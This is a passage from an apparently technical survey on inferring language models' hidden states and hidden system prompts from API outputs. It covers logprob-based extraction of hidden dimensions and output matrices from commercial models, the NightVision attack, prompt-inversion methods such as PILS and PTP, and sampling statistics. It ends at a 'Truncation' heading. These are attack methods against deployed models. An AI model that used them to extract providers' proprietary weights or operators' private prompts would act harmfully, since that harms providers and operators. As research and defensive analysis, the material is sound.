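The 35 and 20 percent figures apply only to a single greedy reply to a single prompt, so they are not a ceiling on what outputs can reveal. Greedy decoding discards nearly all of the distribution. Suppose the model gives "Ada" a probability of 0.87 under one system prompt and 0.60 under another. Greedy decoding returns "Ada" both times, however often the user asks. At a temperature of 1, the first assistant would say "Ada" in about 87 of 100 replies and the second in about 60, so repeated sampling could separate two system prompts that are indistinguishable under greedy decoding. Liu and colleagues left rules other than greedy selection to future work.

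Several prompts also do better than one. If the reply to one question is consistent with system prompts A, B and C, and the reply to another only with B and D, then B is the only candidate left. (What this narrows down is the system prompt, since the activations differ between the two questions.)

It is less clear how the results would change with realistic system prompts. A single token is a weak instruction, and many choices of token may hardly affect a reply about a film. A few hundred words telling the model to be Ada should affect its replies more noticeably. But there are far more possible long prompts than single tokens, and many are paraphrases of each other that would be very hard to tell apart. Confusing two paraphrases does no harm if the user only wants to know the persona.

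### From text to activations and back

A newer theorem can look like a contradiction of these results. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that a language model almost never maps two different texts to the same hidden state. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. If r(s) is the final hidden state at the last token of a text s, the theorem is that

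s ≠ s′ implies r(s) ≠ r(s′)

with probability one over the random weights from which training starts.

The proof treats the distance between r(s) and r(s′) as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of zero volume. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing one choice of weights for which the two states differ. Weights drawn at random from a continuous range therefore have zero probability of making the states coincide. For example, if a model has a single weight w, and one text gives the state w while another gives w², the states coincide only when w is 0 or 1. Nikolaou and colleagues also show that gradient descent does not move the weights onto such values.

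They also searched directly for collisions by comparing the last-token states of 100,000 texts from sources such as Wikipedia and public code. They found none among about five billion pairs in each model. At the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the two closest states were 0.620 apart, while the threshold for a collision was 0.000001. In a harder test on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 3 1B, they took the ten texts with the closest states, added every token in the vocabulary to each, one at a time, and again found no collisions among more than 343 billion pairs.

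Much of the evidence for real models comes from these searches, because the theorem describes an idealised kind of training. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the theorem to every layer and lists common practices that its assumptions exclude, including gradient clipping and low-precision updates. In Llama 3 and Qwen models, von Strauss found no collisions at full precision or after rounding the activations to 8 bits. Rounding them to 4 bits produced a modest number of collisions, mostly in deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found none at 4 bits, but they rounded the weights, so the activations could still take many more values. Von Strauss also found that, in the pairs that were hardest to separate, each changed token moved the state less when the context was longer.

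#### Recovering a prompt from activations

If every text has its own hidden state, then someone who has the states can in principle recover the text. Nikolaou and colleagues do this with an algorithm called SIPIT. The hidden state at the first position depends only on the first token, so SIPIT runs the model on one candidate token after another until the computed state matches the observed one. It then keeps that token and repeats the search for each later position, using a gradient to choose which candidates to try early.

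On GPT-2 Small, SIPIT recovered all 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without error, in 28 seconds on average. Trying candidates in random order also worked but took more than an hour. On a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B, SIPIT recovered 50 ten-token prompts after trying roughly 270 tokens (about 0.2 percent of the vocabulary) at each position.

SIPIT needs the weights and the hidden states at every position of a layer. The theorem guarantees that the last state alone is enough to identify the text, but Nikolaou and colleagues give no efficient method for that case. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes the difficulty as computing the one correct answer efficiently. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) argues that any system that stores or transmits hidden states is in effect handling a copy of the user's text, which is a practical concern for providers.

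An API user has text and wants to infer activations. Different hidden system prompts produce different hidden states, because the map from prompt to hidden state is injective, but many different hidden states can lead to the same chosen tokens. The results of Liu and colleagues fit this account, since their system prompts produced distinct internal trajectories but identical replies.

Injectivity has one unwelcome consequence for the API user. If two different system prompts always give different hidden states, a user who has narrowed the prompt down to ten candidates is left with ten possible hidden states. These states may still be close to each other, which could be good enough for answering a question about persona.

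The title of Nikolaou and colleagues' paper uses "invertible" in a restricted sense. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that the usual architectures are not strictly invertible, because layers such as attention can map different vectors to the same result. They become invertible only when the inputs are restricted, for example to real text. The theorem is therefore compatible with Venkatesh and Kurapath's argument that many internal changes have the same effect on the output. They consider arbitrary vectors added to the activations, and most of those vectors don't correspond to any text.

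### Same answer now, different answers later

Liu and colleagues define the meaning of a text as the set of all texts that put the model into the same mental state, and suppose that each set contains many texts. If Nikolaou and colleagues are right, each set contains only one text when the states must be exactly equal. A more useful definition has to count states as equivalent when they lead to nearly the same later outputs. Computer scientists have long compared the states of simple machines by their possible futures, and the approach suits API users, who can observe a state only through the outputs that follow it.

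One matching answer is weak evidence that two hidden states can't be told apart from outputs. Suppose one hidden system prompt is "Your name is Ada" and another is "Your name is Ada. Never offer a refund." Both assistants answer "Ada" when asked for a name, but they may answer differently when asked about a broken kettle.

Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden APIs in Language Models*, built a test around such cases, which they call forked futures. (The "API" of their title is an interface between computations inside the network and has nothing to do with a web service.) The test starts from a text that describes some situation, such as the contents of a few memory registers in a small program. The model processes the text, and Ma and colleagues save the hidden state h before they choose the next question, so the state can't contain any trace of it. They then continue from the same point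 in several ways, for example by asking the model to check a value, copy a register or carry out an update. Each operation k leads to a distribution over the next output:

σₖ(h) = p(y | text so far, k)

The collection of these distributions over all operations is the state's future signature. To compare two states, Ma and colleagues average the difference between their signatures over the operations:

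FSD(h, h′) = average over k of JS(σₖ(h), σₖ(h′))

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and reaches its maximum when they have no outcome in common.

Ma and colleagues' test material includes pairs of states that give the same current answer but have different signatures. For example, register A might hold 3 in two programs, while register B holds 5 in the first and 8 in the second. A question about register A gets the answer 3 in both cases. After an instruction to copy B into A, the same question should get 5 in the first program and 8 in the second. The material also includes groups of texts that describe the same situation in different words, whose signatures should match. Together, the pairs and groups prevent a method from succeeding by reading off the current answer or the wording.

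#### What the 0.216 and 0.294 nats measure

Ma and colleagues studied how a model organises the information it will need for later questions by fitting four kinds of compressed code to its hidden states. The "Shared" code uses one summary of the state for all operations, and the "Local" code keeps a separate summary for each. The "Mixture" code blends the two, and the "Distributed" code spreads the information over several components. The test set had 3,020 texts about relations, programs and proofs.

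They judged each code by its description length. This is the cost, in nats, of encoding the future signatures with the help of the code, plus a charge for the code's own complexity. One nat is about 1.44 bits. In both models that they studied in detail, the Shared code was the shortest and the Local code came next:

| Model | Shared | Local | Saving (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.292 | 1.508 | 0.216 (0.161 to 0.278) |
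| Llama-3-8B | 1.187 | 1.481 | 0.294 (0.208 to 0.391) |

The compression gains suggest that the model can be described compactly as keeping one summary that several later computations use. They do not measure how much better an observer can tell states apart by asking later questions.

The Shared code was hardly more accurate than the others. The average FSD between the original states and the ones rebuilt from the code was 0.341 for Qwen and 0.328 for Llama, and within each model the four codes differed by at most 0.011. The maximum Jensen–Shannon divergence, which would mean the rebuilt states had nothing in common with the originals, is 0.693 or 1, depending on the base of the logarithm, so these distances are about a third to a half of the maximum. The size of the saving also depends on the complexity penalty that Ma and colleagues chose.

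Two further experiments make the Shared interpretation more plausible. When Ma and colleagues transplanted the Shared code from one text's hidden state into another's, the model gave the donor text's result in 91 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for the Local code. They also built 16 small models whose internal organisation they knew, and their method classified 14 correctly. But it wrongly identified a shared summary in one of the 12 models that lacked one, an error rate of 8.3 percent, which exceeded their tolerance of 5 percent.

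#### Forking a conversation from outside

The compression and transplant experiments require activations, but the future signature consists of output probabilities, so an API user can estimate part of it. The user can resend the same conversation several times with a different last question each time, and so compare several futures of one context. The earlier replies have to be identical in every copy, because changing one would change the context.

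For the two Ada prompts, such a user could make copies of the conversation right after the greeting and ask about the name, a refund and a late delivery, each in its own copy. If the weights and settings are the same, a difference in the distribution of answers to any one question is enough to tell the two hidden states apart.

Showing that two hidden states always produce the same outputs is much harder than showing that they differ, because states that agree on every input tested may still differ on the next one. In a deterministic machine with n states, a sequence of at most n − 1 inputs can separate any two distinguishable states, so an observer knows when to stop testing. This bound is too large to be useful for a language model, since Llama 3.1 8B has about 10⁵¹ possible contexts of just ten tokens. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their equivalences hold only for the operations they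 tested, and that a new operation could distinguish states that had looked the same.

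## What token probabilities reveal

When an API returns enough token probabilities at one position, a user can calculate the model's final hidden state there, or at least a linear transformation of it. In 2024, researchers used this method to find the size of the hidden state in commercial models. Others have since used it on open models to reconstruct prompts from outputs.

### From logprobs to the final hidden state

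The logits are z = W h. If the final hidden state h has d numbers, so does each row of W, and a token's logit is the dot product of its own row with h. Suppose a toy model has d = 2, a vocabulary of four tokens and the hidden state h = (1.2, −0.4):

| Token | Row of W | Logit | Probability | Logprob | Logprob minus token 4's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1.2 | 0.460 | −0.776 | 1.2 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | −0.4 | 0.093 | −2.376 | −0.4 |
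| 3 | (1, 1) | 0.8 | 0.308 | −1.176 | 0.8 |
| 4 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.139 | −1.976 | 0 |

At a temperature of 1, a token's logprob is its logit minus a normalising term:

log pᵢ = zᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The normalising term is the same for every token, so it cancels when a user subtracts one logprob from another. If wᵢ is token i's row of W, then

log pᵢ − log p₄ = (wᵢ − w₄) · h

In the toy model w₄ is zero, so the differences for tokens 1 and 2 are the two entries of h. Token 3's row is the sum of the first two rows, so its difference must be 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8. If the API's logprobs gave 1.0 instead, either a different matrix produced them or some software adjusted the scores.

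The same reasoning applies to full-size models. W has only d columns, so all the logit vectors lie in a space of at most d dimensions, however large the vocabulary is. Researchers call this limit the softmax bottleneck. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) proves it, along with a matching result for probabilities. For Llama 3.1 8B, 4,097 logprobs are normally enough to determine h, and the other 124,000 or so add no information.

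API users rarely get enough logprobs to determine the hidden state. OpenAI's limit of 20 logprobs per position gives 19 differences, each a linear equation in the hidden state's d unknown coordinates. The user also learns the total probability of all the other tokens, which adds one more constraint. In a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B, the set of hidden states consistent with these outputs would still have more than 4,000 dimensions.

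### What is missing without W

Users of a closed model don't know W, and this makes h ambiguous even if they see every logprob. If A is any invertible d × d matrix, then

W h = (W A⁻¹)(A h)

so a model with the matrix W A⁻¹ and the hidden state A h has exactly the same logits. In the toy model, let A turn (x, y) into (x + y, y). The hidden state becomes (0.8, −0.4), and the rows of the matrix become (1, −1), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 0). The logits are still 1.2, −0.4, 0.8 and 0. Since the probabilities can't show which version is real, they determine h only up to an invertible linear map.

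Such a map can change lengths and angles. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, so their cosine distance is 1. The matrix A turns them into (1, 0) and (1, 1), which have a cosine distance of 0.29. A user who recovers two hidden states this way therefore can't determine the cosine distance between the original states, which is the measure Vasilenko used to compare agents.

The transformation does preserve other relationships. Equal states remain equal, and a state halfway between two others stays halfway between them. If a linear classifier can separate two groups of hidden states, another linear classifier can separate their transformed copies. Without knowing W, a user could in principle run a model under two known personas, recover the transformed states from the logprobs of the same set of tokens each time, and learn a direction that distinguishes the personas. But this would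 require thousands of logprobs at each position.

### Measuring commercial models

A user can find d by collecting logit vectors for many prompts and stacking them as the rows of a matrix. Once the matrix has d independent rows, every further row is a combination of those, so the matrix's rank (the number of independent rows) stops rising at d. Real measurements contain noise, which makes the rank misleading. Researchers instead calculate the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the rows vary in each independent direction, and take d to be the number of values before a sharp drop.

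Finlayson and colleagues did this for OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, and so did Carlini, Paleka and colleagues in *Stealing part of a production language model* (2024). The API did not return full logit vectors, so both groups reconstructed them using logit bias.

Suppose an API returns the five most likely tokens. In the version by Finlayson and colleagues, the user adds a large bias β to four tokens at once, which puts them in the top five along with the token that would normally come first. For each biased token,

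zᵢ − z_top = log p′ᵢ − log p′_top − β

where p′ is a probability after the bias. When the shop's customer asks the assistant its name, "Ada" has a logit of 5 and "Max" has a logit of 1. With a bias of 100 on "Max", its logprob would be 96 above that of "Ada". Subtracting the bias gives the true gap of −4.

For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one full vector takes about 25,000 requests at four tokens each. Finlayson and colleagues also found that OpenAI's API returned slightly different probabilities for identical requests, and they estimate that correcting for this raises the number to 133,000. Once the user has d independent vectors, any new one is a combination of them, so about 4,096 of its values determine the rest. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that each new vector then takes roughly 800 requests.

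Finlayson and colleagues estimated that gpt-3.5-turbo has a hidden dimension of about 4,096. Carlini and colleagues also recovered the model's hidden dimension. For less than $20, they extracted the entire output matrices, up to symmetries, of two smaller OpenAI models, Babbage and Ada, and confirmed hidden dimensions of 2,048 for Babbage and 1,024 for Ada. They estimated that extracting gpt-3.5-turbo's matrix would cost less than $2,000.

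According to Ellis and colleagues, these matrices are determined up to an orthogonal transformation, meaning a rotation or reflection. This leaves much less ambiguity than an arbitrary invertible map would, because rotations and reflections preserve lengths and angles. Someone with one of these matrices and enough logprobs could therefore calculate correct cosine distances between final hidden states.

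#### NightVision

After providers restricted logit bias, Ellis and colleagues designed NightVision, an attack that doesn't need it. Without logit bias, a user learns a token's logprob only when the model picks that token. Different prompts produce different tokens, so the matrix of logprobs has many gaps.

NightVision fills the gaps by searching for a common set of tokens that appear under many prompts. Its prompts are strange mixtures of characters, such as emoji, Braille and mathematical symbols. These prompts spread the model's probability over many possible next tokens, so repeated sampling produces a wide range of them. At the largest sample size, Ellis and colleagues drew a million samples per prompt at a temperature of 2. They then discarded prompts and tokens with too many gaps and looked for the drop in the remaining data.

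They estimate the number of layers from the response time. With a long input and a very short output, the time is roughly

time ≈ β L ℓ² d + α

where L is the number of layers and ℓ the length of the input. The constants β and α come from timing open models. The parameter count then follows from a formula for Llama-style models. With the default ratios that Ellis and colleagues use, the formula is approximately 13 L d² + 2 V d, where V is the vocabulary size. For Llama 3.1 8B's true dimensions it gives 8.03 billion, as it should.

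The estimates are much rougher. Across 32 open models with 135 million to 30 billion parameters, the average error in the hidden dimension was 23 percent. NightVision got it exactly right for four models and came within 10 percent for 12. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, its estimates of the layer and parameter counts were off by about 53 percent on average, even when Ellis and colleagues supplied the correct hidden dimension. In another test on larger models, NightVision used its own estimate of the hidden dimension, and the average errors were about 40 percent for the hidden dimension, 25 percent for the layer count and 65 percent for the parameter count.

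NightVision is also expensive. For a model with billions of parameters, it needs more than 200 billion tokens, which would cost more than $200,000 at $1 per million tokens. Ellis and colleagues estimate that it uses 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the attack by Carlini and colleagues. For Llama 3.1 8B, even about 800 billion tokens were too few to show a reliable drop near 4,096. Ellis and colleagues tested only models they ran themselves, so the timing estimates could be worse for a commercial service with unknown hardware.

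NightVision estimates the size of the hidden state, but its approach would not work well for finding out what an ordinary hidden state contains. When the shop's customer asks "What is your name?", nearly every sample is "Ada" or "Assistant". To find out the hidden state's contents, the customer would need logprobs for thousands of other tokens, most of which would almost never appear in the samples.

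### Low rank across whole sequences

The softmax bottleneck concerns only the next token. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, looked for similar structure in everything a model might go on to write. They built what they call an extended logit matrix. Each row is a history a, meaning the text so far. Each column combines a possible continuation f with a candidate next token z, and the entry is

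L(a, (f, z)) = log p(z | a, f) − average over all tokens y of log p(y | a, f)

Each row of the matrix records how one history affects the model's predictions after many different continuations. It resembles the future signature that Ma and colleagues use to compare hidden states. If the matrix has rank r, r numbers can summarise everything a history contributes to later outputs.

Suppose a user measures the logits for 100 questions under three system prompts, and the third prompt's logits are always halfway between those of the other two. If the matrix has low rank, the same relationship will tend to hold for questions the user has not asked.

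Golowich and colleagues tested a range of open models with up to 10,000 histories and 10,000 continuations, keeping 50 candidate tokens for each continuation. The matrices did not have exactly low rank, but their singular values shrank steadily:

σᵢ ≈ C i^(−α)

For OLMo 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the exponent α was about 0.536. If α is above 0.5, a fixed rank can achieve a given accuracy however large the matrix gets, but below 0.5 the necessary rank grows in proportion to the matrix. α hardly changed when Golowich and colleagues looked at smaller parts of the matrix, so they expect it to hold for larger ones too. Nobody can check this for all possible texts, and 0.536 is only slightly above 0.5.

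The softmax bottleneck does not explain this result. OLMo 1B's output matrix already limited its next-token logits before any training, yet the model's α was then only about 0.374. The low rank across sequences appeared early in training.

Golowich and colleagues also used the structure to generate text. They expressed a target history as a weighted sum of other histories. At each step, they summed the other histories' logits with the same weights and sampled the next token. This worked to some extent even when the other histories were scrambled nonsense. The resulting 15-token continuations usually reflected the target, and the probabilities were closer to the model's own than an earlier training checkpoint's were. But to find the weights, they first had to query the model on the target history with many continuations.

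These findings suggest that a model's state could also be defined as the few numbers that best predict its later outputs. A user with full logits could estimate these numbers without knowing anything about the model's layers. The numbers need not correspond to particular activations, but that may not matter to someone who wants to predict the model's behaviour.

A follow-up paper, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025), proves that an efficient algorithm can learn an approximate copy of a model with low logit rank by requesting logits for texts of its choice. Samples of text would not be enough in general, because even a model of rank 2 can encode noisy parity, a problem that researchers widely believe no efficient algorithm can learn from samples.

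The guarantee does not yet cover real models. It requires the approximation error to fall quickly as the rank increases, but in OLMo2 1B the error was roughly proportional to the rank to the power −0.1. At that rate, halving the error requires increasing the rank about 1,000-fold.

### Recovering an unseen prompt

The probabilities also carry information about text the user can't see, such as a system prompt. Work on recovering that text from the probabilities began with *Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023).

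Morris and colleagues first tested how long a single word continues to affect the probabilities. In 100 Wikipedia texts, they replaced one word with a synonym and compared the model's next-token probabilities before and after. The farther the word was from the prediction, the less the probabilities of likely tokens changed. But small differences remained in the full probability vectors at 16-bit precision, mostly among unlikely tokens.

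The researchers then trained a second model, an inverter, to turn these differences back into a prompt. They ran Llama 2 7B on prompts from a collection of 2.33 million and recorded its 32,000 probabilities for the first token of each reply. The inverter, a version of Google's T5 with 222 million parameters, learned to write out the prompt from these probabilities, without anyone asking Llama to reveal it.

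The inverter exactly recovered 27 percent of held-out prompts from the same collection for the base version of Llama 2 and 23 percent for the chat version. It did worse on other kinds of prompts given to the chat version, recovering 8 percent of coding requests and 7 percent of a set of conversational prompts from Anthropic.

The inverter often got details wrong. Given the question of whether John Steinbeck had won the Nobel Prize in the year *Of Mice and Men* came out, it produced a question of the same form about J.D. Salinger, *The Catcher in the Rye* and the Pulitzer Prize. An inverter like this might recover the shop's instruction to adopt a name but get the name wrong.

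The inverter built by Morris and colleagues also needed nearly the entire distribution. When they kept only the most likely tokens, recovery stayed poor until they restored almost all the others. A list of 20 logprobs would therefore have been of little use.

#### Using more than one position

*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) improved on this by using the softmax bottleneck. Its method, PILS (prompt inversion from logprob sequences), subtracts a reference token's logprob from those of other tokens, as in the toy example. This compresses the probabilities at each position into a linear transformation of the final hidden state. In theory d differences are enough, but Nazir and colleagues used about 100 more because some tokens have nearly redundant rows in W.

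For gpt-3.5-turbo, PILS would need about 4,600 logprobs per position instead of 100,277. An attacker could therefore cover 21 positions with fewer logprobs than the old method needed for one. PILS passes the compressed vectors for a series of positions to the inverter, which generates the prompt.

Nazir and colleagues compared PILS with Output2Prompt, a 2024 method that uses only the text of replies. The table shows the percentage of prompts to Llama 2 7B Chat that each method recovered exactly. Both were trained on the kind of prompts in the first results column, but not on the other two kinds.

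| What the inverter receives | Held-out instructions | Coding requests | Conversational prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only (Output2Prompt) | 21.1 | 16.9 | 1.2 |
| Probabilities at 1 position (PILS) | 24.3 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| Probabilities at 16 positions (PILS) | 40.5 | 23.4 | 6.6 |
| Probabilities at 64 positions (PILS, trained on 32) | 51.1 | 60.5 | 13.0 |

PILS did about as well as the 2023 method when it used only one position, so the compression lost little information that the inverter could use. Most of the improvement came from adding positions. On coding requests, plain text even worked better than a full set of probabilities at one position.

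More positions help because models tend to repeat parts of the prompt as they answer. When a hidden prompt asked Llama for a loop that counted down from 10 to 1, the reply began by restating the request. For the prompt "Tell me about a time when you felt afraid", the inverter first produced "scared" and settled on "afraid" only after 22 positions, by which time the reply had mentioned fear. The inverters could also use more positions than they were trained on. One trained on 16 positions recovered 23 percent of the coding requests when given 16 positions and 57 percent when given 32.

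Newer models may be harder to invert. With 32 positions, PILS recovered 33 percent of the held-out instructions for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, compared with 45 percent for Llama 2 Chat. Nazir and colleagues suspect the reason is Llama 3's more extensive safety and instruction training. They did not test any models released after 2024.

System prompts were much harder to recover than user prompts. Nazir and colleagues measured this with token F1, a score out of 100 that combines the proportion of guessed tokens that are in the real prompt with the proportion of the real prompt's tokens that are in the guess. PILS scored 38 and 34 on two collections of system prompts, compared with 89 on the held-out instructions. After further training on just 50 examples from each collection, it scored 51 and 44. A user could often learn the subject of a system prompt but not its exact wording.

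An inverter also has to be trained for the model it targets, using that model's probabilities for prompts the attacker already knows. When Nazir and colleagues trained PILS on Llama 2 7B Chat and applied it to Mistral 7B Instruct, it scored a token F1 of 38 on the held-out instructions, compared with 61 for Output2Prompt when transferred to the same model. They suggest that PILS learns details specific to one model's probabilities, while a method that reads only text has to learn more general patterns.

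### Recovering a prompt from text alone

Morris and colleagues also trained an inverter on Llama's replies without any probabilities. It recovered none of the held-out prompts exactly, but it recovered many of their words. They concluded that the only way for an operator to protect a prompt completely was to return just text, generated at temperature 0.

This now looks too optimistic about text. *PTP*, short for previous-token prediction (Suhail, Naidu and colleagues, 2026), recovers short prompts from a single reply. It trains a language model to predict the previous token instead of the next one, so the model can work backwards from a reply to the prompt.

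To get training data, they had the target model generate up to 256 tokens starting from each token in its vocabulary. They reversed these texts and trained a new model on them from scratch, then fine-tuned it on 400 real prompts with the target model's replies.

On 100 test prompts for Qwen3 0.6B, a very small chat model, Suhail and colleagues report an exact-match score of 65 percent, compared with 25 percent for the best version of Output2Prompt. The inverter scored 17 percent on Llama 2 7B Chat while still using Qwen's architecture and vocabulary. An inverter trained on Qwen could also use GPT-4o's replies to produce prompts similar in meaning to the originals, but it seldom matched the exact tokens.

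The exact-match scores are hard to interpret. A perfectly recovered prompt has a token F1 of 100, so the average token F1 should be at least as high as the percentage of exact matches. But Suhail and colleagues report a token F1 of 64 and an exact-match score of 65, and for Llama the scores are 12 and 17. At least one of the measures must differ from the usual definition, so these scores aren't directly comparable with those for PILS.

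Text reveals less about system prompts. Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, tested existing methods on 500 synthetic system prompts for Llama 2 7B Chat, with one reply to each of eight queries. Output2Prompt recovered none of the prompts exactly, but its guesses averaged 91 out of 100 for similarity in meaning, measured by comparing text embeddings. Nazir and colleagues leave out this measure because it tends to be high for any method. In this test, though, the averages ranged from 44 to 91, so the replies probably did reveal roughly what the system prompts were about.

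Ye and colleagues propose a method that needs the model's weights. A trained encoder converts the model's replies into vectors, and the original model turns those vectors into a guess at the prompt. Across nine collections of prompts, the method improved on earlier ones by an average of 4.77 points in BLEU, which scores the overlap in word sequences between the guess and the real prompt from 0 to 100. An outsider could use it to guess the private system prompt of a web service that runs an open-weight model.

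For an open-weight model, running the model on a recovered prompt also gives the hidden state, but only approximately if the recovered prompt matches the original in meaning but not in wording.

### What the probabilities leave hidden

Even a complete set of logprobs determines only the last layer's vector at each position. The white-box studies of persona mostly used vectors from earlier layers, which a user can't recover from the last layer's vector without the weights.

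The recovered numbers also have no labels. A user might find that two system prompts move the hidden state in a consistent direction without knowing whether it represents a persona, a tone or a preference for short sentences. To find out, the user would have to compare many prompts that differ in only one of these respects.

Some changes to the hidden state have no noticeable effect on the probabilities, as Venkatesh and Kurapath argued. Others change only the probabilities of tokens that the API doesn't report. For example, when a customer asks for the assistant's name, an unseen instruction about refunds may affect only very unlikely tokens, which a list of the top 20 logprobs would leave out.

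## Sampling, temperature and the number of samples

If an API returns no logprobs, a user can still estimate the model's probabilities by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. The number of samples needed depends on the temperature and on how the hidden states being compared differ.

### Estimating a probability by counting

The user needs a probe prompt, a fixed question meant to reveal something about the model's state. The user sends this prompt repeatedly, each time as a separate request, because an earlier answer left in the conversation would change the hidden state. Questions with a few short possible answers work best, since the first token then usually determines which answer the model gives.

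The share of replies that give an answer is an estimate of that answer's probability p. With n independent samples, its standard error is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

When a customer asks the shop's assistant its name, the probability of "Ada" is 0.867 at a temperature of 1. With 100 samples, the standard error of the estimate is 0.034, so the customer would usually count between 80 and 94 replies of "Ada". This is enough to distinguish the assistant from one that answers "Ada" with a probability of 0.60. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take about 1,150 samples, because halving the error requires four times as many.

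Rare answers are harder to estimate. "Max" has a probability of 0.016, so there is a one in five chance that it never appears in 100 samples. The formula would then give a misleading standard error of zero. A better approach is to find the value of p at which the answer would have only a 5 percent chance of never appearing in n samples. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, so after 100 samples without "Max", its probability is likely below 3 percent.

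Some replies fit none of the categories. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) asked Phi-3 Mini, a small open-weight Microsoft model, 193 questions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. They sampled 500 answers per question for each of ten demographic personas. Between 5 and 6 percent of the replies matched none of the permitted answers, and the researchers treated these like a human respondent's failure to answer. For inferring a hidden state, it is better to count invalid replies as a separate category, because two states may produce them at different rates.

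### What temperature does to one token

If pᵢ is a token's probability at a temperature of 1, then sampling at temperature T uses the probabilities

qᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

This follows from the softmax formula, since exp(zᵢ / T) is exp(zᵢ) raised to the power 1/T. A user who knows T can reverse the calculation:

pᵢ = qᵢ^T / Σⱼ qⱼ^T

Suppose three answers have shares of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016 at a temperature of 0.5. Raising each share to the power 0.5 gives 0.931, 0.342 and 0.126. Dividing the results by their sum gives the probabilities at a temperature of 1, which are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

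The reversal works for a single token if the software has not truncated the list. If the user doesn't know T, the shares reveal the gaps between logits only up to a common factor:

ln(qᵢ / qⱼ) = (zᵢ − zⱼ) / T

Logits of 4, 2 and 0 at a temperature of 1 give each answer the same probability as logits of 2, 1 and 0 at a temperature of 0.5. OpenAI doesn't let users set the temperature for GPT-6 Astra, so they can't tell from its answers whether the gaps between logits are large or the temperature is low.

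Temperature has no effect on the hidden state that produces the first token. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, describe how most current serving software draws a token. It generates a random number gᵢ for each token, from a bell-shaped but lopsided curve called the Gumbel distribution, and picks the token with the largest value of

zᵢ + T gᵢ

At a temperature of zero, there is no sampling noise, so the sampler always picks the token with the highest logit. Higher temperatures add more noise but don't change the logits. A single hidden state can therefore give 100 customers 87 replies of "Ada", 12 of "Assistant" and one of "Max" without any change in the persona.

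### Two states that greedy decoding cannot separate

Suppose state A has logits of 2, 1 and 0 for three tokens, and state B has logits of 2, 0 and 1. Greedy decoding returns token 1 in both states, even though the second most likely token is token 2 in A and token 3 in B.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how quickly samples from A build up evidence against B. If aᵢ and bᵢ are token i's probabilities in the two states, then

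D(A‖B) = Σᵢ aᵢ ln(aᵢ / bᵢ)

The logarithm is the evidence that one appearance of token i provides for A over B, in nats, and D is the average evidence per sample. Token 1 provides none, because it is equally likely in both states. Token 2 provides 1/T nats in favour of A, and token 3 provides 1/T nats against it. The divergence is therefore

D(A‖B) = (a₂ − a₃) / T

Evidence of 20 to 1 means that the observed samples are 20 times as probable under A as under B. The log of this ratio is ln 20, or about 3 nats, so the average number of samples needed is about 3 divided by D. The table shows this number when A is the true state.

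| Temperature | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Nats per sample | Samples for 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.0003 | 0.07 | 42 |
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 0.20 | 15 |
| 0.6 | 0.817 | 0.154 | 0.029 | 0.21 | 14 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.155 | 19 |
| 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 | 0.06 | 50 |

At a low temperature, nearly every sample is token 1 and provides no evidence. At a high temperature, tokens 2 and 3 appear often, but at similar rates in both states. The best temperature for this pair is just under 0.6.

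A user should plan for more samples than these averages. At a temperature of 1, each appearance of token 2 adds one nat of evidence and each appearance of token 3 subtracts one, so evidence of 20 to 1 requires token 2 to lead by three appearances. After 19 samples, it has that lead only slightly more than half the time. Reaching it with 95 percent probability takes about 65 samples. At a temperature of 0.25, the evidence changes in steps of four nats, and the first step takes about 55 samples on average rather than 42.

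A user who stops as soon as token 2 leads by three can also be wrong, because token 2 has a 5 percent chance of eventually reaching that lead if B is the true state. The calculation assumes the user already knows both sets of probabilities. Someone who has to estimate them from samples needs more data and a two-sample test.

#### The best temperature depends on the pair

If the second state had logits of 1, 2 and 0 instead, its top token would differ from A's. The best temperature for such a pair is zero, because a single greedy reply is enough to tell them apart.

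The best temperature also scales with the logits, so doubling every logit in A and B doubles it from just under 0.6 to just under 1.2. If the logits were ten times as large (20, 10 and 0 against 20, 0 and 10), sampling at a temperature of 1 would be the same as sampling the original pair at 0.1, and evidence of 20 to 1 would take about 6,600 samples.

This matters for models that don't let users set the temperature. For the original pair, a fixed temperature of 1 adds only a few samples, requiring about 19 instead of 14. It is a serious handicap when the model strongly prefers one answer, and asking a different question may then be more useful than repeating the same one thousands of times.

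### Where the single-token calculation fails

#### Truncation

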